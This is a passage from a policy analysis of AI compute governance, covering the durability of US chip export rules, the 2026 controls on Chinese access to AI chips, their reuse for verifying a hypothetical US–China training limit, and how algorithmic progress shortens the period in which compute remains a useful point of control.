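Compute rules are more likely to last if they have organised supporters. The cloud and diffusion rules would have imposed costs on companies that could afford lobbyists, while the benefits would have gone to a public that had barely heard of them. Restrictions on China have many more defenders in Congress. Caixin Global's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports a vote of 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented chips and so require providers to verify their customers' identities. Even with this support, an earlier version stalled in the Senate after passing the House in 2024, and the current one was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

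A purpose other than AI safety may also help a rule survive, though it was not enough to save the diffusion rule, which was meant to keep chips from China, or the cloud rule, which was meant to stop hackers. A less prominent requirement, in place since November 2023, has lasted. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still fully in force. It mainly restricts Chinese companies and their suppliers, whereas the diffusion rule also restricted allies and American cloud companies, which had more influence in Washington.

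Nobody has tested whether installing equipment to enforce a rule makes the rule more durable. If Commerce had installed landmark servers and trained inspectors, repeal would have wasted that investment, and companies that had paid to comply might have objected less to keeping the system. Nvidia's compulsory tracking software may provide an early test. A tracking system that depends on one company's contracts could survive the repeal of a law, but the company could also end it.

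Timing may have mattered as much as any of this. Trump signed the cloud order a day before leaving office, and Biden's officials published the diffusion rule five days before leaving. When rules are made that late, there is no time to hire staff, establish routines or win supporters for them before the next administration takes over.

Three cases are far too few to separate these explanations. Even if the cases were independent, a true survival rate of 63% would produce three failures about 5% of the time. They weren't independent, because the same change of president affected all three. If they count as a single test, they are compatible with almost any survival rate. They are also an unrepresentative sample, since people study these rules partly because they failed.

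### Do the lost functions come back?

The official reasons for the repeals support a pessimistic reading that compute rules give way when competition intensifies. Trump's officials dropped the diffusion rule in the name of dominance and revoked Biden's order as part of a push for American leadership. If this pattern is typical, d is lowest in the hard case.

But the government has since brought back weaker or narrower versions of the compute rules it abandoned, which suggests that it still needs much of the same information and control.

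| Function | Earlier rule | What existed in early December 2026 | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning about frontier models | Executive Order 14110 | Voluntary early access for the federal government, and reports under state law | A federal duty to report training runs |
| Identifying cloud customers | 2024 cloud proposal | Checks on Chinese customers of foreign data centres that use American chips | Equivalent checks at data centres in the United States |
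| Licensing chip exports | AI diffusion rule | Licences for China and certain other countries, including five with a high risk of smuggling | Worldwide licensing, and controls on model weights |

The voluntary access comes from an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, just over 16 months after revoking Biden's. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", then give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline allowed 90 days, and that the order prohibits any licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in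 Biden's.

A voluntary 30-day review is useful while developers cooperate. But a company in a close race may have strong reasons to skip it, and the review begins when a model is nearly ready, which is too late to prevent its training.

Customer checks returned through export controls. Since January 2026, applicants for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China have had to disclose who will use the chips remotely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In November, BIS extended checks to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The same regulation ended the diffusion rule and imposed the new licences for five countries.

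That return took 18 months from the press release. By September 2025 the administration was planning a replacement framework for sharing AI technology with trusted partners, according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that a draft chip-export rule disappeared from the government's tracking system in March 2026 without explanation.

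A scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, seems to have helped revive the effort. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November regulation the first policy response to the scandal. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the regulation. This is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own rule, and it suggests that BIS was not the rule's main champion.

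The pessimistic and optimistic readings may both be right, but about different rules. Competition with China has given the US government reasons to track Chinese companies' use of American chips and to avoid burdening American developers. Rules for tracking Chinese use have mostly returned as legal requirements, while federal oversight of American developers has returned as a voluntary programme. To slow AI development, the US government would need information about both countries and would have to restrain American companies as well as Chinese ones.

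Gaps also matter when a function does return. In the 37 months since Biden signed his order, a federal duty to report large training runs has existed for about 12. If the government had needed those reports on a random day in that period, there was about a one-in-three chance that the duty was in force. That is below the 0.5 assumed for d, but it is based on one rule and one change of president, and could have been much higher if the 2024 election had gone differently.

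### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Rules that appeal to both parties, such as restrictions on China, therefore have the best prospects until 2029. The Chip Security Act could become law sooner as part of the annual defence bill. If the Senate does not pass the Remote Access Security Act before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

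The new controls on foreign data centres are also vulnerable to repeal. BIS issued them as an interim final rule, the same legal form as the diffusion rule, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles chip smuggling, which could make it harder for the administration to quietly stop enforcing the controls.

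Congress could go further by putting the main duties in a statute, funding the staff for several years at a time, and requiring Commerce to publish how many reports it receives and how many sites it inspects. People could then tell from a sudden drop in those numbers that enforcement had stopped, without waiting for an auditor's decision.

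## Export controls built for US–China rivalry as safety infrastructure

The compute rules with the most support in Washington are the ones aimed at China. Anyone who wants insurance in case alignment proves hard may therefore have to adapt export controls that officials wrote to keep China behind. Export controls and alignment insurance both require records of who has AI chips and who uses them. But a joint slowdown would require both countries to agree to limits, whereas export controls impose them on China alone.

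### From the first controls to the H200

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. A year later it tightened the rules and extended the licence requirement for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A further rule in December 2024 aimed to reduce the risk that American technology would help China make advanced chips (Holland & Knight, 2024).

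Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that it could still sell in China. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that one of these, the H20, has about a sixth of the power of the later H200. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and in July agreed to allow them again. On 8 December, a few weeks after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 as well. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for this for months.

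US licenses led to few sales at first. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in July as negligible. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese government had begun approving imports case by case, starting with ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

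If all that money bought H200s at $40,000 each, China received about 60,000. Researchers had estimated that the new policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million.

### The January 2026 conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Before then, the Bureau (BIS) presumed that it would refuse applications to export advanced chips to China. It now reviews an application case by case if the chip falls below limits on speed and memory bandwidth. The speed limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, where TPP is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200's TPP is about 15,800.

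The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions, including these:

- It must send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which have to keep military users and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely.
- It must list any cloud customers who will use the chips from China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is based in one of them.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, it must not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.
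- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory can't be under Chinese control or have a stake in the sale.
- The total computing power of the chips sent to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product.

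The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay any American orders. The testing requirement also had a financial purpose. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so sending them through an American laboratory subjects them to the 25% import tariff described in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that these conditions go "a substantial fraction of the way" to Plan A's chip rules. The paperwork is similar, but the conditions cover only one class of American chip exported to China, whereas Plan A would cover nearly every AI chip in both countries. The conditions also don't limit the size of a training run, so a Chinese company with a licence could train the most dangerous model it was capable of building, as long as the military had no part in it.

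Enforcement is weak once the chips arrive. BIS promises in the rule to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, but American officials need Beijing's permission to visit a site in China. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a buyer can redirect chips after importing them, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military work. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated 17 minutes of extra paperwork for each, which might be enough time to fill in a form but hardly enough to investigate a buyer's customers.

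The rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China. This makes sense if the aim is to stop them from evading the controls, but it is strange if the aim is monitoring, because an American inspector could visit a data centre in Malaysia much more easily than one in Shenzhen.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could legally use chips abroad that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the 19 November rule narrows this exemption.

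Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

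A "large amount" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a quarter of the European Union's threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as a linked whole. A company that rented just under the limit from each of ten unconnected providers would have about 7,600 H100s, and BIS would have to show that the sites were linked. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology had foreseen this problem. They thought thresholds might have to be ten times lower to catch a job split across ten clusters, which would bring many harmless users under scrutiny.

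The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says are due monthly. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

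One suspected case bears on the choice of countries. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, of passing some of them to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. If the suspicion is correct, a record of the sale would have shown the chips in Singapore, and someone would have had to check whether they were still there.

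The US Bureau of Industry and Security now regulates how people use chips after they are sold, which is the important change for compute governance. A data centre has to keep track of its customers for as long as it operates, whereas a supplier can account for a shipment once. Enforcing a limit on training runs would require much the same tracking.

### What the two purposes share

Sales records, customer checks, trained inspectors and location data would be useful in almost any scheme for slowing AI development. A serial number is as useful for confirming a declaration as it is for blocking a sale.

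The two purposes differ in whom they target. Export controls focus on Chinese companies and the businesses that supply them. American developers are largely exempt, although a misaligned system trained in California would be just as dangerous. According to the November rule, the restrictions should "undermine the ability" of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. A slowdown in AI development would have to restrain the American companies that this policy protects.

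They also differ in who sees the information. Under both 2026 rules, customer lists and ownership records go to BIS. The Chinese government learns nothing about American training runs in return, so the records can't reassure it that the United States is holding back.

Inspectors would start with far more information from a government that consents to inspection than an export officer could get from an unwilling buyer. A company that rents chips through an intermediary will hide its name, so BIS has to find it through payments or corporate records. A government that has signed an agreement wants credit for keeping it, so it may let inspectors copy power logs or rerun samples of its training, though they would still have to look for secret sites.

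### The case for building on rivalry

Supporters of a dual-purpose approach argue first that restrictions on China can win votes that duties for American developers cannot. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). He could support customer checks at data centres around the world for that reason without believing anything about alignment.

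The purposes also overlap on misuse, since the November rule lists weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among the dangers of advanced models.

The other argument is that the United States could use its lead to be more cautious. If the best American system is eight months ahead, its developer could pause development for up to eight months to do safety research without falling behind China. Export controls that lengthen the lead would therefore allow a longer pause.

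It is hard to measure how much time the controls have added. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but says they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. It attributes this to better use of memory and to synthetic data. The Institute for Security and Technology also describes Chinese companies as short of compute, and expected H200 imports to relieve the shortage temporarily.

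Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, yet their best models trail the leading models by only months. At the rate of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be more than two years behind. This calculation is rough, because a Chinese developer may have a larger share of its American rival's compute than the national totals suggest. Still, Chinese developers have evidently made up much of the difference through rented chips, distillation, published research or their own efficiency. The controls have therefore restricted Chinese compute much more clearly than they have delayed Chinese models.

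If the controls account for half of an eight-month American lead, which is a generous assumption, they have created room for a four-month pause. That could be enough to fix a specific fault in a new system, but it is very little if alignment takes decades. An American company that paused alone would also lose ground to its American rivals, which would keep training.

The political argument also weakens when a government would need it, because officials who supported the controls to protect America's lead are unlikely to welcome a proposal to give up that lead for safety research.

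### Distrust and self-sufficiency

Chinese officials already suspect that American chips contain backdoors, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects stricter customer checks to make countries more worried about espionage and more eager to have their own computing power. Each new condition might therefore shorten the period in which American companies have any influence over Chinese AI.

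The memo also describes reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyer also buys Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. James reports that American licences allow ByteDance and Tencent to buy H200s, thought to be up to 100,000 for each company, but that most of these chips must stay outside the mainland. James thinks Chinese chips have already cornered the home market.

Chinese chip production is growing from a low base. Researchers cited in the memo expected Chinese factories to make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. But Plan A's hypothetical covert project has half a million chips, and American sales records would not include any made by Chinese factories.

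Export controls can succeed against a rival and still make verification harder. Suppose, hypothetically, that China would have 3 million American chips and 1 million of its own without controls, and half a million American chips and 1.5 million of its own with them. The controls would cut its total from 4 million to 2 million, but they would also raise the number of chips without any American record from 1 million to 1.5 million.

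Beijing set ambitious targets for domestic chipmaking in 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls, so the controls probably sped up a push for self-sufficiency that China would have made anyway. If so, lifting them now would bring fewer Chinese chips into a tracking system than critics of the controls might hope.

A ban on Nvidia's chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Huawei can supply to them. The equipment restrictions may be more useful for a future agreement, because they limit the number of chips missing from American records.

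### Controls as bargaining chips

The H200 decision followed a summit, and another control changed even more quickly. On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms those companies own. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended this "Affiliates Rule" six weeks later, from 10 November, with the restrictions due to return after a year. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* discusses the suspension alongside a Chinese promise to license exports of rare earths and several other minerals.

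Identifying a subsidiary's owner is a basic part of knowing a customer. A safety regulator would need to do it continuously, but here the government used the requirement to bargain for minerals. Miller & Chevalier see a wider change in 2025 and early 2026, with the government increasingly using export controls as a foreign policy tool instead of mainly for national security.

Frequent changes also affect countries whose help an agreement would need. Chatham House argues that American policy has been so inconsistent that allies in the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, cannot plan around it. Malaysia and Singapore now face the threat of import restrictions if they tolerate evasion. They might cooperate with inspections because of that threat, but would have little reason to continue once it was gone.

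The ability to trade away export controls can also be an advantage. If the United States wanted China to accept inspectors, it would need to offer something in return, and access to chips is one of the few things that Chinese developers want and the United States controls. A government that trades the controls for minerals in 2025 has less to offer for inspections later.

### Denying and verifying

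An agency that spends years enforcing export controls will get better at refusing sales. An export officer who is unsure about a buyer can reject the application, and under the January rule officers must still presume refusal in most cases. A treaty inspector has to determine whether a violation occurred, because either a false accusation or a missed violation could end the agreement. The inspector must also show the other side how they reached their conclusion, which an export agency would normally keep secret.

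The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has some experience of verification. Its mission statement, printed below its announcement of the November rule, mentions "treaty compliance" as well as export control. The agency administers American duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which include receiving foreign inspectors at chemical plants. The Commerce Department also collects reports on nuclear activities for an international agency, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). A chip agreement could draw on the people who do this work, because they have skills that nobody practices by enforcing export rules, such as protecting a company's secrets during an inspection and proving that their own country is complying.

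### A joint limit in 2028

Suppose that in 2028 the US and China agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for two years and to let each other check compliance. Suppose also that the 2026 export rules are still in force and that BIS has enforced them reasonably well.

The November threshold would be a good starting point for deciding which sites to inspect. Even at the H100's full 8-bit speed, a site of 12 million TPP would need just over two years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could therefore ignore an isolated site below that size, and the existing definition of linked data centres would help them find groups of small sites working together. But they would have to count all of a site's compute, not just the part it supplies to Chinese companies.

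| Part | What the two governments could reuse | What they would have to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales records | American export filings and the monthly reports on chips in the five countries | Records of Huawei's production and of chips inside the United States |
| Customer checks | Ownership files and methods for tracing shell companies | Checks on American customers, and on what all customers are training |
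| Laboratory tests | Methods for measuring a chip's speed and memory | A laboratory that China trusts, since the January rule excludes any under Chinese control |
| Inspectors | Staff who can recognise diverted or fake equipment | A legal right for each country's inspectors to enter the other's data centres |
| Location data | Landmark servers and software for Nvidia's chips | Servers that both sides can examine, and a system for Chinese chips |
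| Enforcement | Threats against companies and countries that help cheats | An agreed procedure for accusations and responses |

The exemption for recommendation systems does little harm in an export rule, but under the agreement a developer could hide a training run in a cluster it claims is used to choose advertisements. Inspectors would have to verify what such clusters were doing.

The reusable parts would save the most time in third countries. By early 2028 BIS would have more than a year of reports on chips in Southeast Asia and Brazil, and data centres there would have files on their Chinese customers. Reconstructing these records after a crisis would be slow, and some companies would have destroyed theirs. The American files would be much less useful inside China, because they would cover only the chips that Nvidia and other American companies had sold there legally. The United States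 would have a similar gap in its records of chips at home.

Beijing would probably demand an end to the export controls as a condition of signing. Washington could agree to sell chips only to declared sites and release them in batches, each after a successful round of inspections. Every chip sold this way would have a known serial number and location, so a larger share of China's compute would be tracked. China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed, but small batches would limit that loss. They would also give Beijing a reason to keep admitting inspectors while it waited for the next shipment.

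## How long compute remains a useful point of control

Even if the 2028 agreement held and both governments kept every training run below 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would protect people less each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer operations. Developers can also spread a run over many small sites, or get more out of a modest model by running it for longer. Carlsmith calls the difficulties algorithmic progress creates one of his biggest uncertainties about international slowdowns.

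### The catch-up calculation

The 8-month halving time that he uses comes from a 2024 study, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. A covert project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute catches up once the same result takes a tenth as many operations, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or 2.2 years. In general:

catch-up time = halving time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ project's compute)

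A project with 1% of the leader's compute needs 6.6 halvings, or 4.4 years.

Each tenfold cut in a covert project's compute therefore adds the same 2.2 years. Using chip tracking to shrink the project from 1% of the leader's compute to 0.1% would gain no more time than shrinking it from 10% to 1%, and would probably be much harder.

Stopping early also adds time. If a dangerous system would take ten times as much compute as the leader's last model, a project that had matched that model would still need another 2.2 years to build one. But governments that stop earlier give up more of the benefits of AI.

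The calculation assumes that the project's compute never grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys increases about 1.3-fold a year. If a project could replace its chips every year on a fixed budget, it would catch up from 10% in only about 1.8 years.

### Newer estimates

Epoch AI estimated from 231 language models that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Its range was 5 to 14 months, so a project with 1% of the leader's compute might need anywhere from 2.8 to 7.8 years to match the leader's current performance. The estimate covers only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the progress since.

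Most later estimates are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei of about 4-fold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guessed 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

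MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures something closer to what a covert project would do. It tracks how quickly the least compute anyone had used to reach a given test score fell between 2023 and 2025. One way of averaging the results gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, and another gives 16-fold. Its overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

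A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the result depended on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. The author removed the two models in question, which lowered the 60-fold figure to 44-fold but left the 16-fold figure unchanged. The reader accepted this and still thought the method overstated progress, but forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one score level.

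These high rates partly reflect followers learning from leaders. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that was distilled from a larger one and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the training compute. A covert project could use distillation to catch up with a paused leader, especially if the public could still use the leader's models. Distillation would help much less once the project had caught up, since there would be no stronger model to learn from.

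### Would progress slow down during a pause?

Much of the measured algorithmic progress may depend on developers using more compute each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two innovations.

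If this is right, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress for everyone, and a small covert project would gain less from a new algorithm than a large developer would. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their trend line extends five orders of magnitude beyond their data. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, and a pause might not slow improvements in data as much.

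A covert project would also be short of compute for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and experiment compute are equally important, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. In that model, a project with as much labour as the whole field but only 1% of its compute would make discoveries at a tenth of the field's pace, and its catch-up time would rise from 4.4 years to 44.

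Governments should not count on 44 years, because a covert project could also use published research, stolen ideas and distillation. But judging by the model, its speed would depend heavily on how much it could learn from others, including from any algorithms published under Plan A.

AI-assisted research could increase the pace instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending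 on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, points out that if overall progress doubled in speed, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more, because capabilities also depend on training compute. If compute grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. At that pace, an 8-month halving time becomes 2.7 to 4 months. A project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in 9 to 13 months, and one with 1% in 18 to 27 months.

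| Assumed pace | Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the 2024 estimate, because a pause slows research | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
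| 2024 estimate sped up 2.5 times by AI | 13-fold | 11 months | 1.8 years |
| MIRI's overall guess | 20-fold | 9 months | 1.5 years |

Progress could be faster than the table suggests, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with 2024 and 2025, when progress may already have been faster than Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. If the starting pace was 10-fold a year and AI doubled or tripled that pace, a project with 1% of the leader's compute would need only 8 to 12 months.

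But Anthropic achieved its speed-up with some of the world's best models and a great deal of compute to run them. A covert project would have neither at first. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also lists a July 2026 report arguing that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up and recombining their work.

### Training on scattered chips

Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange their accumulated changes. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only every 38 minutes.

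At 16-bit precision, a full set of changes to a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 20 gigabytes. Sending that every 38 minutes needs a connection of about 70 megabits a second, which many homes have. A 400-billion-parameter model would need about 2.8 gigabits a second, too much for most homes but not for a small data centre. Connection speed alone would therefore not stop a project from linking a few dozen hidden sites.

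So far, decentralised training is far behind the frontier. The largest decentralised run, which used advanced AI chips, was 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, which gives no source for the figure. With that much compute, a project would need 6.6 years to match today's leading models at the 2024 rate of algorithmic progress, or three years if compute requirements fell 10-fold a year. Decentralised runs could also grow in the meantime. Ansari cites researchers who find it unclear how far decentralised methods can keep up with the frontier.

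Scattering the chips hides a project from satellite images and power records much more easily than from a chip registry, because the project still has to get the chips. Scattering also helps developers disguise the work. Ansari describes a RAND model in which a run of 5.8×10²³ FLOP could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the whole run would need approval, but jobs just below 10²² FLOP would not.

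A registry of data-centre chips would miss consumer devices, but these are a poor substitute. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, allowing for their limited memory and slow connections. Better algorithms would reduce that share. If the compute requirement halved every 8 months and the new algorithms worked equally well on phones, then after four years, training a model equal to today's frontier model would take about 0.1% of the devices. That is still millions of devices, and although a government might be able to commandeer that many, it could hardly do so in secret.

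### Compute spent on running models

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it writes out more intermediate steps, or if it makes many attempts and a checker picks the best one. Two users of the same model can therefore get very different abilities from it, and thresholds based on training compute don't include the extra compute used to run it this way.

Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, also weakens the thresholds. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI doing more post-training on a smaller model. A training-compute threshold set between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

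Using more compute to run models makes training compute thresholds less effective, but it can make data centres more important. A covert project that stole a leading model would still need chips to run it at scale. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimates that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much compute to run their models as ordinary users do, and so can do much more with the same models.

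Suppose a developer wants to run 100,000 copies of a 400-billion-parameter model to do AI research, each writing 50 tokens a second. At 40% utilisation, this would take about 10,000 H100s, and probably several times more in practice. In a year the copies would use about 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, more than the American states' threshold for training. The site would need a large supply of power and chips, which inspectors could find. A project that could hide only 1,000 H100s could run only a tenth as many copies.

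Inspectors would then have to distinguish AI systems doing research from AI systems serving customers. Ansari notes that there is still no comprehensive framework for governing this kind of compute, and that existing ways of telling training from other work may fail as the two become more alike. The advantage of large sites also shrinks for any fixed task as algorithms improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms for running models become about three times as efficient each year, so after two years the 100,000 copies might need only about 1,100 H100s.

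### Tightening the limits

Carlsmith suggests compute limits that tighten as algorithms improve. This works until the limit falls below what inspectors can detect. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP when a slowdown begins, and that inspectors can find any group of 1,000 or more H100s. A group of 1,000 could perform 3.4×10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. The compute needed for the dangerous system would fall to that level in about five and a half years at the 2024 rate, or two and a half years if it fell 10-fold a year.

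MIRI's draft limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites is much stricter. If inspectors could enforce it, the same calculation would give about nine and a half years at the 2024 rate and a little over four at the faster one. The extra time would require monitoring universities and small companies, and the calculation assumes that nobody links several small groups of chips together.

Limits on algorithmic research could gain more time, but they are harder to verify than limits on compute. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could enforce such limits at home. He doubts that one government could be confident that another country isn't doing the research in secret, and he thinks the surveillance needed for that confidence would be much scarier than compute monitoring.

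### A rough range

How long compute rules remain useful depends on when you start counting. Before a slowdown, they can keep covering the leading developers as long as those developers need huge numbers of chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs is growing about 5-fold a year. But once a developer has built a particular system, the compute needed to build a similar one starts to fall.

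The table suggests that compute would remain a useful point of control for between nine months and nearly nine years after a slowdown begins. Two to five years seems a reasonable guess if governments can keep every covert project to about 1% of the leader's compute. The fastest estimates include gains from distillation and growing training runs, and a pause would reduce those gains. The 2024 estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and most of the help that AI now gives researchers. If a covert project had 10% of the leader's compute, or could use AI to speed up its research as much as Anthropic has, one year would be more realistic.

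Carlsmith similarly thinks that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic systems for at least a few years. He considers algorithmic progress a serious and potentially fatal obstacle to pauses lasting decades. Slow Chinese progress on chips would help a coalition that excluded China. Hardware controls take a long time to develop, so some might arrive after they would have been most useful.

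Even if compute remains a useful point of control for only a few years, those years could provide much of the benefit, because researchers would probably make the easiest safety improvements first. Suppose the risk from misalignment starts at 40% and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. Four years would remove about 14 percentage points and twenty years about 35, so the first fifth of the time would provide two-fifths of the benefit. If alignment needs a breakthrough that takes decades, as MIRI fears, four years might achieve very little.

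In the earlier formula, this kind of decay affects r, the share of the loss averted, as well as d, the chance that the infrastructure works when needed. The tools could work on the first day of a slowdown but fail before researchers had finished their work.

The clearest reason to shorten the estimate would be a small team with about a thousand chips matching the best current models without using a larger model's outputs. That would show that developers can catch up quickly without copying a leader or having much compute for experiments. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained some of its leading 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is weaker evidence, because the company had far more compute than that for the research that made those runs efficient.
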